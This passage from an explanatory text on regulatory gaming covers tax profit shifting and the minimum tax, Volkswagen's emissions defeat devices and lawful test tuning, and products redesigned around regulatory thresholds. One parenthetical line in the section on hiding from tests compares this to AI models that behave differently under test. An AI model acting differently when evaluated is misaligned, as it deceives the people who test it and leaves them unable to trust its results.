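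Newer estimates are similar. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2023) used multinationals' country-by-country profit reports and estimated that more than $850 billion was shifted in 2017. Gidron and colleagues repeated the wage method with later data and put the 2023 total at $1,038 billion. That was 34 percent of foreign profits, slightly below the 2015 share, and it cost governments about 8 percent of their corporate tax revenue.

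The small decline combines a fall among American companies with a rise among all others. American companies shifted more than 50 percent of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41 percent in 2023, while the share for other companies went from 27 to 31 percent. Both groups faced a campaign that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had launched in 2015 to enforce the existing rules more strictly. Only the American companies also got a big tax cut at home, under a law passed in December 2017 that lowered the American rate from 35 to 21 percent. A dollar of profit moved to a haven with no tax then saved 21 cents instead of 35. The same law brought in a minimum tax on some foreign income and other measures against shifting, so the fall can't be attributed to the lower rate alone. Britain, by contrast, raised its rate by 5 points between 2015 and 2023, and its estimated losses grew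 from 18 to 23 percent of corporate tax revenue.

In the terms used for the plant under an emissions limit, the American law lowered the shadow price, while the OECD campaign tried to raise the cost of tuning. Evidence from two countries over a few years can't establish that lowering the shadow price works better, and Gidron and colleagues call their analysis provisional.

### Substance over form

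Courts were looking for a general answer to tax avoidance long before multinationals began shifting profits to Bermuda. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in a second company, and she wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But the law let shareholders receive shares tax-free as part of a corporate reorganization. So she created a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved the new company six days later, receiving the shares herself. She immediately sold them for about $133,000 and reported only a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate.

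In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against Evelyn Gregory even though every step of her transaction matched the wording of the tax statute. The Court accepted that people may lower their taxes by any means the law permits. But the company she had set up for the transaction had done no business and was never meant to do any. The transaction was in substance a dividend, and in the Court's view it was not the kind of reorganization that Congress had in mind.

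Britain's highest court took the opposite view four months later. The Duke of Westminster could deduct an annuity from his taxable income but not his gardener's wages, so he signed a deed promising the gardener a yearly sum, on the understanding that the gardener would keep working and not ask for most of his wages. The judges relied on the deed, treated the payments as an annuity, and allowed the deduction.

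American courts developed the *Gregory* decision into the economic substance doctrine, an anti-avoidance standard that looks at the purpose or economic substance of an arrangement and not only at its form. Some courts upheld a deal if it had either a business purpose or a real economic effect, while others insisted on both. In 2010, Congress required both. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose apart from that tax. A taxpayer who fails the test owes the tax plus a penalty of 20 percent of it, or 40 percent if the tax return did not disclose the transaction.

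The penalty matters because a scheme may be worth trying even when it will probably fail. Suppose a company pays $1 million for a deal that produces a paper loss of $50 million, which saves $17.5 million at a tax rate of 35 percent. If the worst outcome is having to pay the tax after all, the deal is worth buying unless the chance of losing to the tax authority exceeds 94 percent. A penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax lowers that threshold to 79 percent, and a 40 percent penalty lowers it to 67 percent. These figures leave out interest, legal fees and reputational damage. Because the tax authority has to notice the deal before it can challenge it, the deal may still be worthwhile for a company with a weak legal argument.

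Many other countries have written a general anti-avoidance rule into their tax codes, including Australia in 1981, Canada in 1988 and Britain in 2013. The European Union has required its members to have one since 2019. The British rule is deliberately narrow and applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable. Canada's original rule had no penalty, so a taxpayer who lost was hardly worse off for having tried. In 2024 Canada added a penalty of 25 percent of the tax saved.

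David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the best-known case for such standards around the turn of the century. He argued mainly that they let the rest of the tax code be simpler. If judges can strike down odd transactions, the legislature can write a short rule for ordinary ones instead of a long rule that covers every trick in advance. He was not much troubled that standards make tax planning riskier, because planning of this sort benefits only the planner.

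Textualists, the judges and scholars who hold that courts should apply a statute's words as written, object. They argue that people can obey only a law they can read, and that judges who ask what Congress meant may end up enforcing their own opinions. The uncertainty also affects companies making ordinary business decisions. A firm that merges two subsidiaries to cut costs, and saves tax by doing so, may not know beforehand whether an official will find its purpose substantial enough.

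Lavoie counters in *Subverting the Rule of Law* that literal reading itself encourages bad behavior, because a manager who can point to the text no longer feels bound by anything else, and an adviser with doubts has no legal ground for saying no. His main example is Enron, whose advisers built elaborate transactions designed to be technically legal. A congressional committee that examined the transactions concluded that they showed the need for strong anti-avoidance rules. However, Enron is weak evidence for a theory of how judges shape morals because, as Lavoie concedes, many other things were wrong there, including an auditor that also earned fees as the company's consultant.

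The effect of anti-avoidance standards on avoidance is hard to measure, because a scheme that a lawyer talks a client out of leaves no record and governments often tighten several rules at once. There is more evidence on a related standard, the arm's-length principle, which requires companies in the same group to charge each other what they would charge an unrelated company. The principle would end most profit shifting if it were enforced perfectly, but there is often no outside price to compare. For example, nobody sells the sole rights to a successful search engine to an unrelated company. Gidron and colleagues cite several studies in which stricter enforcement seems mainly to have created more work for tax professionals.

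The *Gregory* test would also have been hard to apply to the double Irish. Mrs. Gregory's company existed for six days and did nothing. Holdings owned valuable rights for years and signed contracts that actually determined who received the money, and Sales employed people in Dublin. A court trying to establish where the profit was really earned would have had to divide it between writing the software in California and selling it in Europe, and the economics of the business does not determine a single split.

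### A minimum rate

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed to a different approach, a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals. If a group's tax rate in any country is below 15 percent, some government collects the difference, so nobody has to decide where a profit belongs. The tax applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, and the first countries introduced it in 2024.

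Suppose a French group books €100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. The top-up is 10 percent, or €10 million. The low-tax country can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, France can collect it from the parent company. If France had not adopted the system, other countries where the group operates could collect it from its subsidiaries there. A haven that refuses to take part therefore gives up revenue without lowering the companies' tax bills.

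The minimum tax reduces the reward for shifting profits but does not remove it. If the group would pay 25 percent at home, moving a euro to a haven with no tax used to save 25 cents and now saves 10. The tax also exempts an amount of profit based on the group's payroll and physical assets in the country. If the exempt amount is 5 percent and the group has €200 million of wages and buildings in the low-tax country, it can earn €10 million there free of the top-up. This gives companies a reason to move real jobs to low-tax countries, where before they might have moved only paperwork. Moving the jobs is avoidance if the government wanted to keep that activity at home, but not if it only wanted profits to follow real activity.

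The United States never adopted the system and objected most to the last step, under which other countries could tax a group on profits made in America. In May 2025, Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did this. According to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*, the other G7 members agreed in June to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the tax in return.

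The wider group of countries adopted the exemption on January 5, 2026. According to Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*, a group with an American parent can choose to owe nothing under the second and third steps, anywhere in the world, on the ground that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits adequately. It must still pay any top-up tax that a low-tax country itself charges, so it pays 15 percent on profit booked in a haven with such a tax, as other groups do. In a haven without one, it faces only the American minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax is calculated on the group's combined foreign profits, so high taxes paid in Germany can offset low taxes in the haven.

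The exemption also changes havens' incentives. Under the original design, if a haven did not impose a top-up tax, another government would have collected the revenue. Now havens can again use low taxes to attract American companies. According to the same Mondaq article, some foreign groups may respond by moving their parent companies to the United States. In The Independent's *US-based multinational companies will be exempt from global tax deal*, the American Treasury secretary calls the exemption a victory for sovereignty, while a campaigner for tax transparency says it lets the most profitable American companies "keep parking profits in tax havens."

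Early results of the global minimum tax are modest. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* reports that the OECD once projected the tax would raise global corporate tax revenue by 6.5 to 8.1 percent and now estimates 2.4 to 3.4 percent for 2024. The institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the tax, attributes the shortfall to old data that overstated profit shifting, countries that did not join, and exemptions that any political compromise was bound to include. On this account, the shortfall could have arisen without companies finding a way around the rules.

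Baumgart, Blaufus and Paczkowski (2026), in *Expected burdens of the global minimum tax*, examined companies' own disclosures. Most said that the tax applied to them, but only 22.5 percent reported owing any, and a few firms accounted for much of the total. We would see this pattern if most large companies had never made much use of havens, if they had used havens and stopped, or if they had rearranged their affairs so that the calculation came out at 15 percent. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) says that all of this is happening to some extent, with companies complying, restructuring and in some cases sidestepping the spirit of the tax.

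Gidron and colleagues suggest that the lower profit-shifting figures for 2021 and 2022 could reflect companies preparing for the tax before 2024. But the share had already dropped to 31 percent in 2020, and it rose back to 34 percent in 2023, when companies should have been finishing their preparations.

Governments wrote the minimum tax, but they have adapted to it more visibly than companies have. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, find that low-tax countries still compete for business through incentives designed to fit the new rules. A country might raise its tax rate to 15 percent and return some of the money as a credit for research or hiring, in a form that the minimum tax treats leniently. The January 2026 agreement made more such incentives acceptable.

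### Loopholes that someone asked for

Negotiators deliberately and publicly created the American exemption to save the rest of the agreement, even though it leaves a gap between the minimum tax and its stated aim. Many provisions called loopholes have a similar history. Schneier cites the special break for oil and gas partnerships in the American tax law of 2017. He distinguishes exploiting a flaw in the tax code from influencing the process that writes it. A company that lobbies for an exemption and then uses it is not exploiting a mistake by the drafters.

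Other gaps arise by accident and later gain defenders. The American Treasury wrote the check-the-box regulations to end tedious disputes over whether a business counted as a company or a partnership. Multinationals soon saw that they could use the regulations to make a royalty between two foreign subsidiaries be ignored for American tax purposes. In 1998 the Treasury announced that it would stop this use, but companies and members of Congress protested, and it withdrew the plan within months. In 2006 Congress passed an exemption that allowed much the same result without the regulations.

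## Vehicle emissions tests: defeat devices and lawful tuning

For decades, the officials who approved new cars in the United States and Europe judged a model's emissions mainly by how it performed on rollers in a laboratory. This gave them much less evidence than a tax official, who can demand a company's contracts and question its directors.

### A drive on rollers

In a laboratory emissions test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while the car stays in place. A driver follows a speed trace, which sets the required speed for every second, while instruments analyze the exhaust. The American city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and imitates 17.77 kilometers of urban driving with frequent stops. Regulators also fix the temperature of the room and the condition of the car. They publish all of this in advance so that any laboratory can repeat the test and get comparable results. Contag,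 Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that this openness also lets manufacturers alter a car's behavior for the test, a practice known in the trade as "cycle beating."

Makers of diesel cars had a strong reason to weaken emissions controls outside the test. When fuel burns hot with plenty of oxygen, it produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage lungs and help form smog. An engine can reduce NOx by feeding some of its exhaust back into the cylinders, but this produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the American standard was 120,000. Other engines clean the exhaust by injecting a urea fluid, which drivers don't like having to refill.

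### How Volkswagen's software recognized the test

A defeat device is equipment or software that lets emission controls work in the official test but weakens them on the road. It has to distinguish the test from ordinary driving and have a second mode for running the engine. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors tied the second mode to the air conditioning in its Cadillacs. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off. When a driver switched it on, the engine computer changed to a richer fuel mixture, which stopped the engine from stalling but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit.

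Volkswagen's method was far more elaborate. Contag and colleagues reconstructed it from the software and from technical documents that circulate among car-tuning enthusiasts. They could not be certain that the documents were authentic, but they checked the key parts against the code.

1. When the engine starts, the software checks that the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil are within set ranges. If they are, it assumes that a test may be under way and runs the engine cleanly.
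2. As the car moves, the software tracks the distance covered against the time elapsed. It compares the result with several corridors, each drawn around one or more official test cycles.
3. Once the car has strayed outside every corridor at least once, the software rules out a test and switches to its road settings.
4. Versions from 2009 onward added a steering check to three of the corridors. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second counted as leaving them, since a car on rollers has no corners to take.

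A commuter who drives on a highway at a steady 110 kilometers an hour covers the distance of the American city cycle in under ten minutes instead of 31, so the car soon leaves the range of distances and times that the software treated as a test. The software's only errors were to classify road driving as a test, which made the car run cleanly for a while without anyone noticing. If it had classified a test as road driving, Volkswagen could have lost its approval.

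These checks set a single variable, which the engine software used at many points to choose between two sets of values. This choice could change how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust it recirculated. The documents call the variable the "acoustic condition," as if it concerned engine noise.

Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, appears to have written the code, and carmakers activated it by filling in the values. Contag and colleagues built a tool to search for it and found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 versions of the software, spanning eight years. They also found a cruder device in the Fiat 500X. For the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, about the length of a standard test, the car could clean out its NOx trap on a schedule labeled for official approval. After that it cleaned the trap less often, on a "real driving" schedule. Fiat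 Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, but a timer can have much the same effect without detecting one.

### How the scheme came out

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's result made it unlikely that the instruments or the roads had caused the Volkswagens' high readings.

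Volkswagen told regulators that the high emissions had technical causes and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators retested the cars and found that emissions were still high. They and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then said they would not approve the next year's models unless Volkswagen explained the emissions. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

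Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that the EPA's first notice of violation, on September 18, 2015, covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their NOx emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the defeat device software. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back cars and compensating owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid a further $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison.

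The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, or about €2,700 for each car. If compliant equipment would have cost €300 a car, managers who foresaw the scandal's cost would have expected to profit from cheating only if they put the chance of discovery below about 11 percent. But they had little reason to foresee it. General Motors had paid a fine of $11 million for the Cadillacs, about $23 a car, plus the cost of a recall. And no laboratory test had revealed Volkswagen's software in more than six years.

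### The truck engines of the 1990s

American regulators had already seen the same method on a large scale. Heavy truck engines had to pass a test of about 20 minutes that imitated stop-and-go driving. Their computers kept NOx low in those conditions, but during steady highway driving they changed the timing of fuel injection to save fuel, and NOx rose to as much as three times the limit. In October 1998, seven manufacturers, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled with the government over about 1.3 million engines. They agreed to spend about $1 billion in total, including $83.4 million in penalties, with much of the money going to develop cleaner engines. They did not admit breaking the law and argued that saving fuel on the highway was a legitimate aim.

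The English judge Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, traces Europe's ban on defeat devices to a report that Bernd Lange, a member of the European Parliament, wrote in March 1997. Lange later recalled that he had the American truck engines in mind, and his definition of a defeat device closely followed the American one.

The European Parliament's committee also saw a problem that the ban would not solve. Laboratories tested cars at room temperature, although many real trips are short and start with a cold engine. The committee's draft report predicted that "manufacturers will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle." A car could meet very strict limits in the laboratory and still pollute more in the cold than an ordinary car would, even without software that recognized the test.

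### Tuning within the rules

Official figures for fuel use came from the same kind of test, and in Europe carmakers had many lawful ways to improve them. The old European cycle lasted less than 20 minutes and involved gentle acceleration. Engineers could tape over the gaps around doors, pump up the tires, charge the battery fully beforehand and test the lightest version of a model. A company could also declare a carbon dioxide (CO2) figure up to 4 percent below the laboratory's measurement. Each trick lowered the official figures a little, and engineers got better at combining them.

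The ICCT tracked the effect by comparing official figures with fuel records from hundreds of thousands of drivers. These are the main results from its successive reports.

| Cars first registered in | Real fuel use above the official figure |
|---|---|
| 2001 | About 9% |
| 2011 | About 25% |
| 2013 | 38% |
| 2014 | 40% |
| 2015 | 42% |
| 2016 | 42% |
| 2017 | 39% |

The ICCT revised its sample between reports, so the small drop in 2017 may not mean much. Part of the gap has innocent causes. The test left out air conditioning, for example, and few people drive as gently as the cycle requires. But driving habits changed far too little in 14 years to explain why the gap more than quadrupled.

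Average official emissions of new cars in the European Union fell by about 50 grams of CO2 per kilometer between 2001 and 2015, from about 170 to 120. If we add 9 percent to the 2001 figure and 42 percent to the 2015 figure to estimate emissions on the road, the fall was only about 15 grams, from about 185 to 170.

The EU began to limit the average CO2 rating of each company's new cars, with a looser limit for heavier ones. In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Reynaert (2020) writes that the policy aimed for an 18 percent cut. Using data on car sales from 1998 to 2011, Reynaert finds that companies lowered their ratings by 14 percent. They relied on better technology and on gaming the test, rather than selling smaller cars or steering buyers toward their cleaner models.

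Reynaert also estimated an economic model of the car market to judge whether the policy was worth its cost. The policy missed its target for actual emissions, and its benefits did not cover what it cost buyers and manufacturers. But Reynaert estimates that the same standard with a better test would have been worthwhile. Companies would have had to install more technology, which would have made cars more expensive, but the extra cut in emissions would have justified the price. Reynaert attributes the weak enforcement to European politics, so the loose test was not simply an oversight.

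### Why buyers can gain from a gamed test

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, conclude that car buyers often benefit overall from misleading fuel ratings, although one would expect them to be the main victims.

Suppose a rule requires a lower CO2 rating. A company can comply with technology that costs €1,000 a car and saves the driver €600 of fuel over the car's life, or it can get the same rating by gaming the test, which costs €100 and saves no fuel. Competition forces the company to pass its costs on to the buyer in full. Compared with having no rule, the buyer is €400 worse off with the technology but only €100 worse off with gaming. Gaming therefore leaves the buyer €300 better off than honest compliance would.

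Some buyers will also choose the wrong car because they believe the rating. This mistake costs them at most €600, the imaginary saving that swayed them, and people who would have bought the car anyway lose nothing. If one buyer in ten makes the mistake, buyers lose at most €60 on average and are still at least €240 ahead. But €600 buys about 400 liters of fuel, so the gamed car emits roughly an extra tonne of CO2, which harms people who had no part in the sale.

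In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European market, under a wide range of assumptions, the effect on prices was about ten times as large as the harm from mistaken choices. Their conclusion depends on a strict rule, because without one companies would not have had to install the expensive technology and gaming would only mislead buyers. It also depends on competition, since a company that kept the €900 it saved would leave its customers worse off.

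This helps explain why customers did so little to stop the practice. Rivals were no better placed to stop it. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that when all other companies are honest, a policy roughly triples what a single company gains by gaming, so each company faces more pressure to join in.

### Repairing the test

After the 2015 Volkswagen notice, regulators tried to make their tests harder to recognize. Within days, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations designed to look for defeat devices, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. It did not tell them what these would involve. Software that looks for known speed traces will not recognize an unpublished one. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emissions by testing the car, without access to its code.

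As one of three larger changes, the EU introduced a new laboratory test cycle in September 2017. The cycle lasts 30 minutes, reaches higher speeds and leaves manufacturers less room to prepare cars in ways that improve their results. In its German data, the ICCT found that the gap between official and real fuel use was about 8 percent for cars registered in 2018 but grew to about 14 percent by 2022.

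The change of test cycle also briefly gave carmakers, which had spent years lowering their CO2 readings, a reason to raise them. The EU planned to base each company's CO2 limits after 2020 on its own results under the new test, so a high figure in 2020 would mean a looser limit later. In 2018 the European Commission reported that companies were declaring values on average 4.5 percent higher than those they had measured. It had also seen evidence of tests run with drained batteries and with the function that stops the engine at red lights switched off. The EU responded by basing the later limits on measured values.

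The second change was an on-road test, which also began in September 2017. A technician fits portable instruments to the car and drives it in ordinary traffic. The test has no fixed speed trace, though the rules limit temperature, altitude and driving style. At first a diesel could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer, or 168 milligrams. The EU cut this multiple to 1.43 in 2020 and later to 1.1. Roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded much lower NOx from diesels approved under the on-road test than from older ones. The on-road test is probably the most successful of the three changes, because an engine has to run cleanly across a wide range of driving to pass. But it limits pollutants such as NOx and not CO2, so it did nothing to close the gap in fuel use.

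The third change was a fuel meter. Since 2021 every new car in the EU has had to record its fuel use and distance travelled. The meter covers all driving, so software has no separate test to recognize. The Commission's first large set of results, published in 2024, showed that new petrol cars from 2021 used about 24 percent more fuel than their official figures, and diesels about 18 percent more. The meter has improved the information without changing what companies must achieve, because their limits still depend on laboratory tests. If the EU based the limits on the meter, companies would have a reason to make it read low.

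### Plug-in hybrids

The fuel meters revealed a much larger gap for plug-in hybrids, which can run for some distance on a battery and otherwise burn petrol or diesel. A laboratory can measure the car in each mode but cannot find out how often its owner will plug it in. European rules therefore assume a share of electric driving, called the utility factor, which rises with the car's electric range. If we ignore the little fuel that the car burns in electric mode,

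official emissions = (1 − utility factor) × emissions with the battery empty

Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 150 grams of CO2 per kilometer with its battery empty, and its electric range gives it a utility factor, the share of distance it is assumed to drive on electricity, of 80 percent. Its official figure is 30 grams per kilometer. If its owner actually drives 27 percent of the distance on electricity, it emits about 110 grams per kilometer.

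Those shares are close to the European averages. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, analyzed on-board data from plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2023 and found that the cars covered 27 percent of their distance on electricity, while the official figures were based on 84 percent. The Commission calculated that plug-in hybrids from 2021 emitted 3.5 times their official figure. For cars from 2023, Transport & Environment put the ratio at almost five. Larger batteries had raised the assumed share of electric driving, but actual emissions had hardly changed.

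This result did not require tampering with any car. The assumed share of electric driving was based on records of how far people drive in a day, and on the idea that they would start each day with a full battery. Several governments then gave tax breaks to company cars with low official emissions. These attracted drivers who had little reason to plug in because their employers paid for their fuel. A 2022 study by the ICCT and the Fraunhofer institute estimated that plug-in hybrid company cars covered only 11 to 15 percent of their distance on electricity, compared with 45 to 49 percent for private ones. Like the Phillips curve, the official assumption was based on the behavior of people who did not yet face the policy.

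A 2023 regulation corrects the assumption in two steps. For a car with an electric range of 60 kilometers, the assumed share falls from about 80 percent to 50 and then to 30, which would raise the official figure in the example from 30 grams to 75 and then to 105. The first step has applied to all new cars since January 2026. The second is due to apply to new models in 2027 and to all new cars in 2028, and the German carmakers' association has campaigned against it.

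Companies can recover some of the lost advantage with a bigger battery. Under the first step, increasing the range from 60 to 100 kilometers raises the assumed share from about 50 percent to 66. Emissions on the road will also fall if owners charge the bigger battery, but otherwise it will only make the car heavier.

### Hiding from a test and optimizing for it

Volkswagen's engineers needed software that could tell a test from a road, and the company had to mislead regulators who asked why the two readings differed. The truth would have ended the scheme. An engineer who tapes over the gaps around a car door can explain exactly what the tape is for, and the test result still stands. A search of the code, a whistleblower or a heavy penalty can therefore stop a company from hiding, but none of them does anything about permitted tuning. Only a better test does. (The same distinction applies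 to AI models that behave differently under test.)

Many cases fall between defeat devices and lawful tuning. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in realistic conditions. According to an article from the University of Michigan, about 90 percent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and emissions averaged more than six times the limit. The manufacturers claimed an exemption for devices that protect the engine, and did not hide what their software did.

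A common example is the thermal window, in which an engine recirculates less exhaust in cold or hot weather than in mild weather. The manufacturer says that the reduction prevents harmful deposits. The software senses only the temperature, but it is always mild in a laboratory, so the car is always at its cleanest there. American rules require a manufacturer applying for approval to list every device that can alter the emission controls and to justify each one, whereas European rules on disclosure and penalties were different (ICCT, 2016).

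European courts have disagreed about how to distinguish defeat devices from lawful tuning. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a thermal window, which kept emissions controls fully effective only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, was a defeat device. It added that protecting the engine could not justify a device that would have to operate for most of the year.

England's High Court took a narrower view on July 10, 2026, in claims by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars. The owners alleged roughly 40 kinds of defeat device, only about seven of which allegedly recognized the test. They argued that emission controls must work almost as well on the road as in the laboratory. According to Cockerill, that standard would have made nearly every diesel of the period illegal, while some manufacturers' arguments would have allowed almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

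The High Court's summary of its judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), defines a defeat device by its purpose. The device must sense some feature of the test and be intended to make the emissions controls work better during the test than on the road. Worse performance outside the test is not enough, and both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's limits on the road. Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026) reports that, of 20 sample vehicles, only one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models contained prohibited devices. Under a broader definition, the High Court would have found devices in cars from every manufacturer in the trial, though most of the allegations would still have failed.

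A test based on purpose identifies deception more accurately, but purpose is harder to prove. An engineer can usually give more than one reason for a setting, and the court found no entirely satisfactory way to isolate the effect of a single setting on NOx. Such a test also gives companies a reason to choose devices that respond to ordinary conditions, such as cold weather, but also produce better results in the laboratory.

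On October 8 the judge refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) says the owners' lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission.

The remaining dispute is over whether the owners lost money. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) predicts that the owners will argue they overpaid, since a car that complied would have cost more to make than the one they got. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports the company's reply that drivers suffered no loss. Reynaert and Sallee's reasoning partly supports that reply, because a buyer who paid less for a car with weaker controls may have lost nothing. The exhaust harmed the people who breathed it, but these claims are about what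 the owners paid.

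## Products redesigned around a threshold: cars and AI chips

Many rules are stricter for some products than for others. A fuel economy standard may set a lower target for heavy cars, because they burn more fuel and their makers would otherwise find it much harder to comply. A company can then comply by making a car more efficient or by making it heavier. Added weight permanently changes the car that customers buy, whereas taping over the gaps around a test car's doors improves only the test result.

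*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) examines rules of this kind, which target one characteristic, here fuel economy, but also make compliance depend on a secondary attribute, here weight. American fuel standards use a car's size in the same way, refrigerator standards use capacity, and many labor and pollution laws exempt small firms.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel economy standard was lower for heavier cars, dropping at specific weights. The table shows five of the weight thresholds that applied from 2001 to 2008, and how many cars weighed exactly as much as each one.

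| Weight where the standard drops (kg) | Standard just below it (km per liter) | Standard from that weight up (km per liter) | Cars at that weight, as a multiple of the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | 17.9 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,270 | 16.0 | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,520 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,770 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| 2,020 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 |

Suppose a car weighs 1,500 kg and travels 12 km on a liter, so it misses its target of 13 km. If the maker adds 20 kg, the car might travel only 11.9 km, but its target drops to 10.5. Japan applied the standard to the average of all the cars a company sold, so this car's surplus over its target can now offset a model that falls short of its own. Adding another 20 kg would gain the company nothing, because the target doesn't drop again until 1,770 kg.

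Ito and Sallee had data on every version of every new car sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into groups 10 kg wide and fitted a smooth curve to the groups away from the steps. The curve gave the expected number of cars at each step, after they corrected for the cars that had moved there from lighter groups.

In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with more and narrower steps, and the clusters moved to the new weights. This shift is the most convincing evidence, because neither engineering nor buyers' tastes would explain a move to exactly those weights.

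Companies made about 10 percent of the models heavier, by an average of 110 kg, or roughly a tenth of the car's weight. The method assumes that no car moved up more than one step, so the true figure may be higher.

Buyers received a subsidy of about $1,000 for any model that met the 2009 reform's new standard early, or $700 for the tiny vehicles known as kei cars. Ito and Sallee followed 675 models from 2008 to 2012. Most ordinary cars that became eligible had gained both fuel economy and weight. But at kei cars' weights, the standard hardly falls as weight rises, and most kei cars that became eligible had improved their fuel economy while losing a little weight. Kei car buyers may care more about fuel, which could explain part of the difference.

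Ito and Sallee put the cost of the extra weight at about $1 billion a year, counting deaths but not fuel. Heavier cars are more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars, and an extra 110 kg raises the chance that a car is involved in a death during its lifetime by about 0.02 percentage points. At $9.3 million per life, that is roughly $2,000 for each heavier car. If a tenth of the five million cars sold each year are heavier, the total is $1 billion. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. One weakness is that the tenth is a share of models, not sales, so the cost is lower if the heavier models sell badly.

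The standard was stepped by weight because a single flat standard would have made makers of large cars spend far more than makers of small ones to save the same amount of fuel. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018), a summary of the published version of the research, reports that the weight-based standard cost less than a flat standard without credit trading, but twice as much as a flat standard with it. Under a flat standard with trading, a company that can save fuel cheaply does more than it must and sells the surplus to one that can't, and no company gains by adding weight.

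Governments in Japan and the United States chose how steeply their standards should fall with a car's weight or size by fitting a line to the cars already on the market. Ito and Sallee show that this slope is best only if companies never change a car's weight or size in response. This is the mistake Lucas described, because officials measured cars made by companies that did not yet face the new standard.

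### Thresholds on fuel economy itself

A threshold can also apply to the thing a rule is meant to improve. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied the American Gas Guzzler Tax and the fuel economy labels required on new cars. They found that carmakers fine-tuned their cars' fuel economy ratings to just qualify for better treatment.

Under the tax, a maker owes nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 on one rated slightly lower. Over 12,000 miles, a car that actually gets 22.5 uses about 2.4 gallons less than one that gets 22.4. The maker would spend up to $1,000 a car for that tiny saving, but the tax gives it no reason to reach 23, or to stay at 23 if a little more power would help sell the car.

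### A car that counted as a truck

In 2000 Chrysler began selling the PT Cruiser, a retro-styled car based on the compact Dodge Neon. American rules required each company's cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon, but its light trucks, which included SUVs and minivans, had to average only 20.7. According to CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating*, Chrysler flattened the rear floor and made the back seats removable, and regulators accepted the Cruiser as a truck. A spokesman for the federal car safety agency told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that it qualified because the floor behind the front seats was flat when the back seats were removed.

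At 27 miles per gallon, the Cruiser raised the average of Chrysler's trucks, though it would have slightly lowered the average of its cars. Ten Cruisers would offset about six 15-mpg SUVs. A Sierra Club campaigner overstated the effect by telling CBS News that each Cruiser let the company sell one more giant gas guzzler. The standard averages the fuel used per mile, so one Cruiser and one 15-mpg SUV average 19.3 mpg, which is too low to meet the standard.

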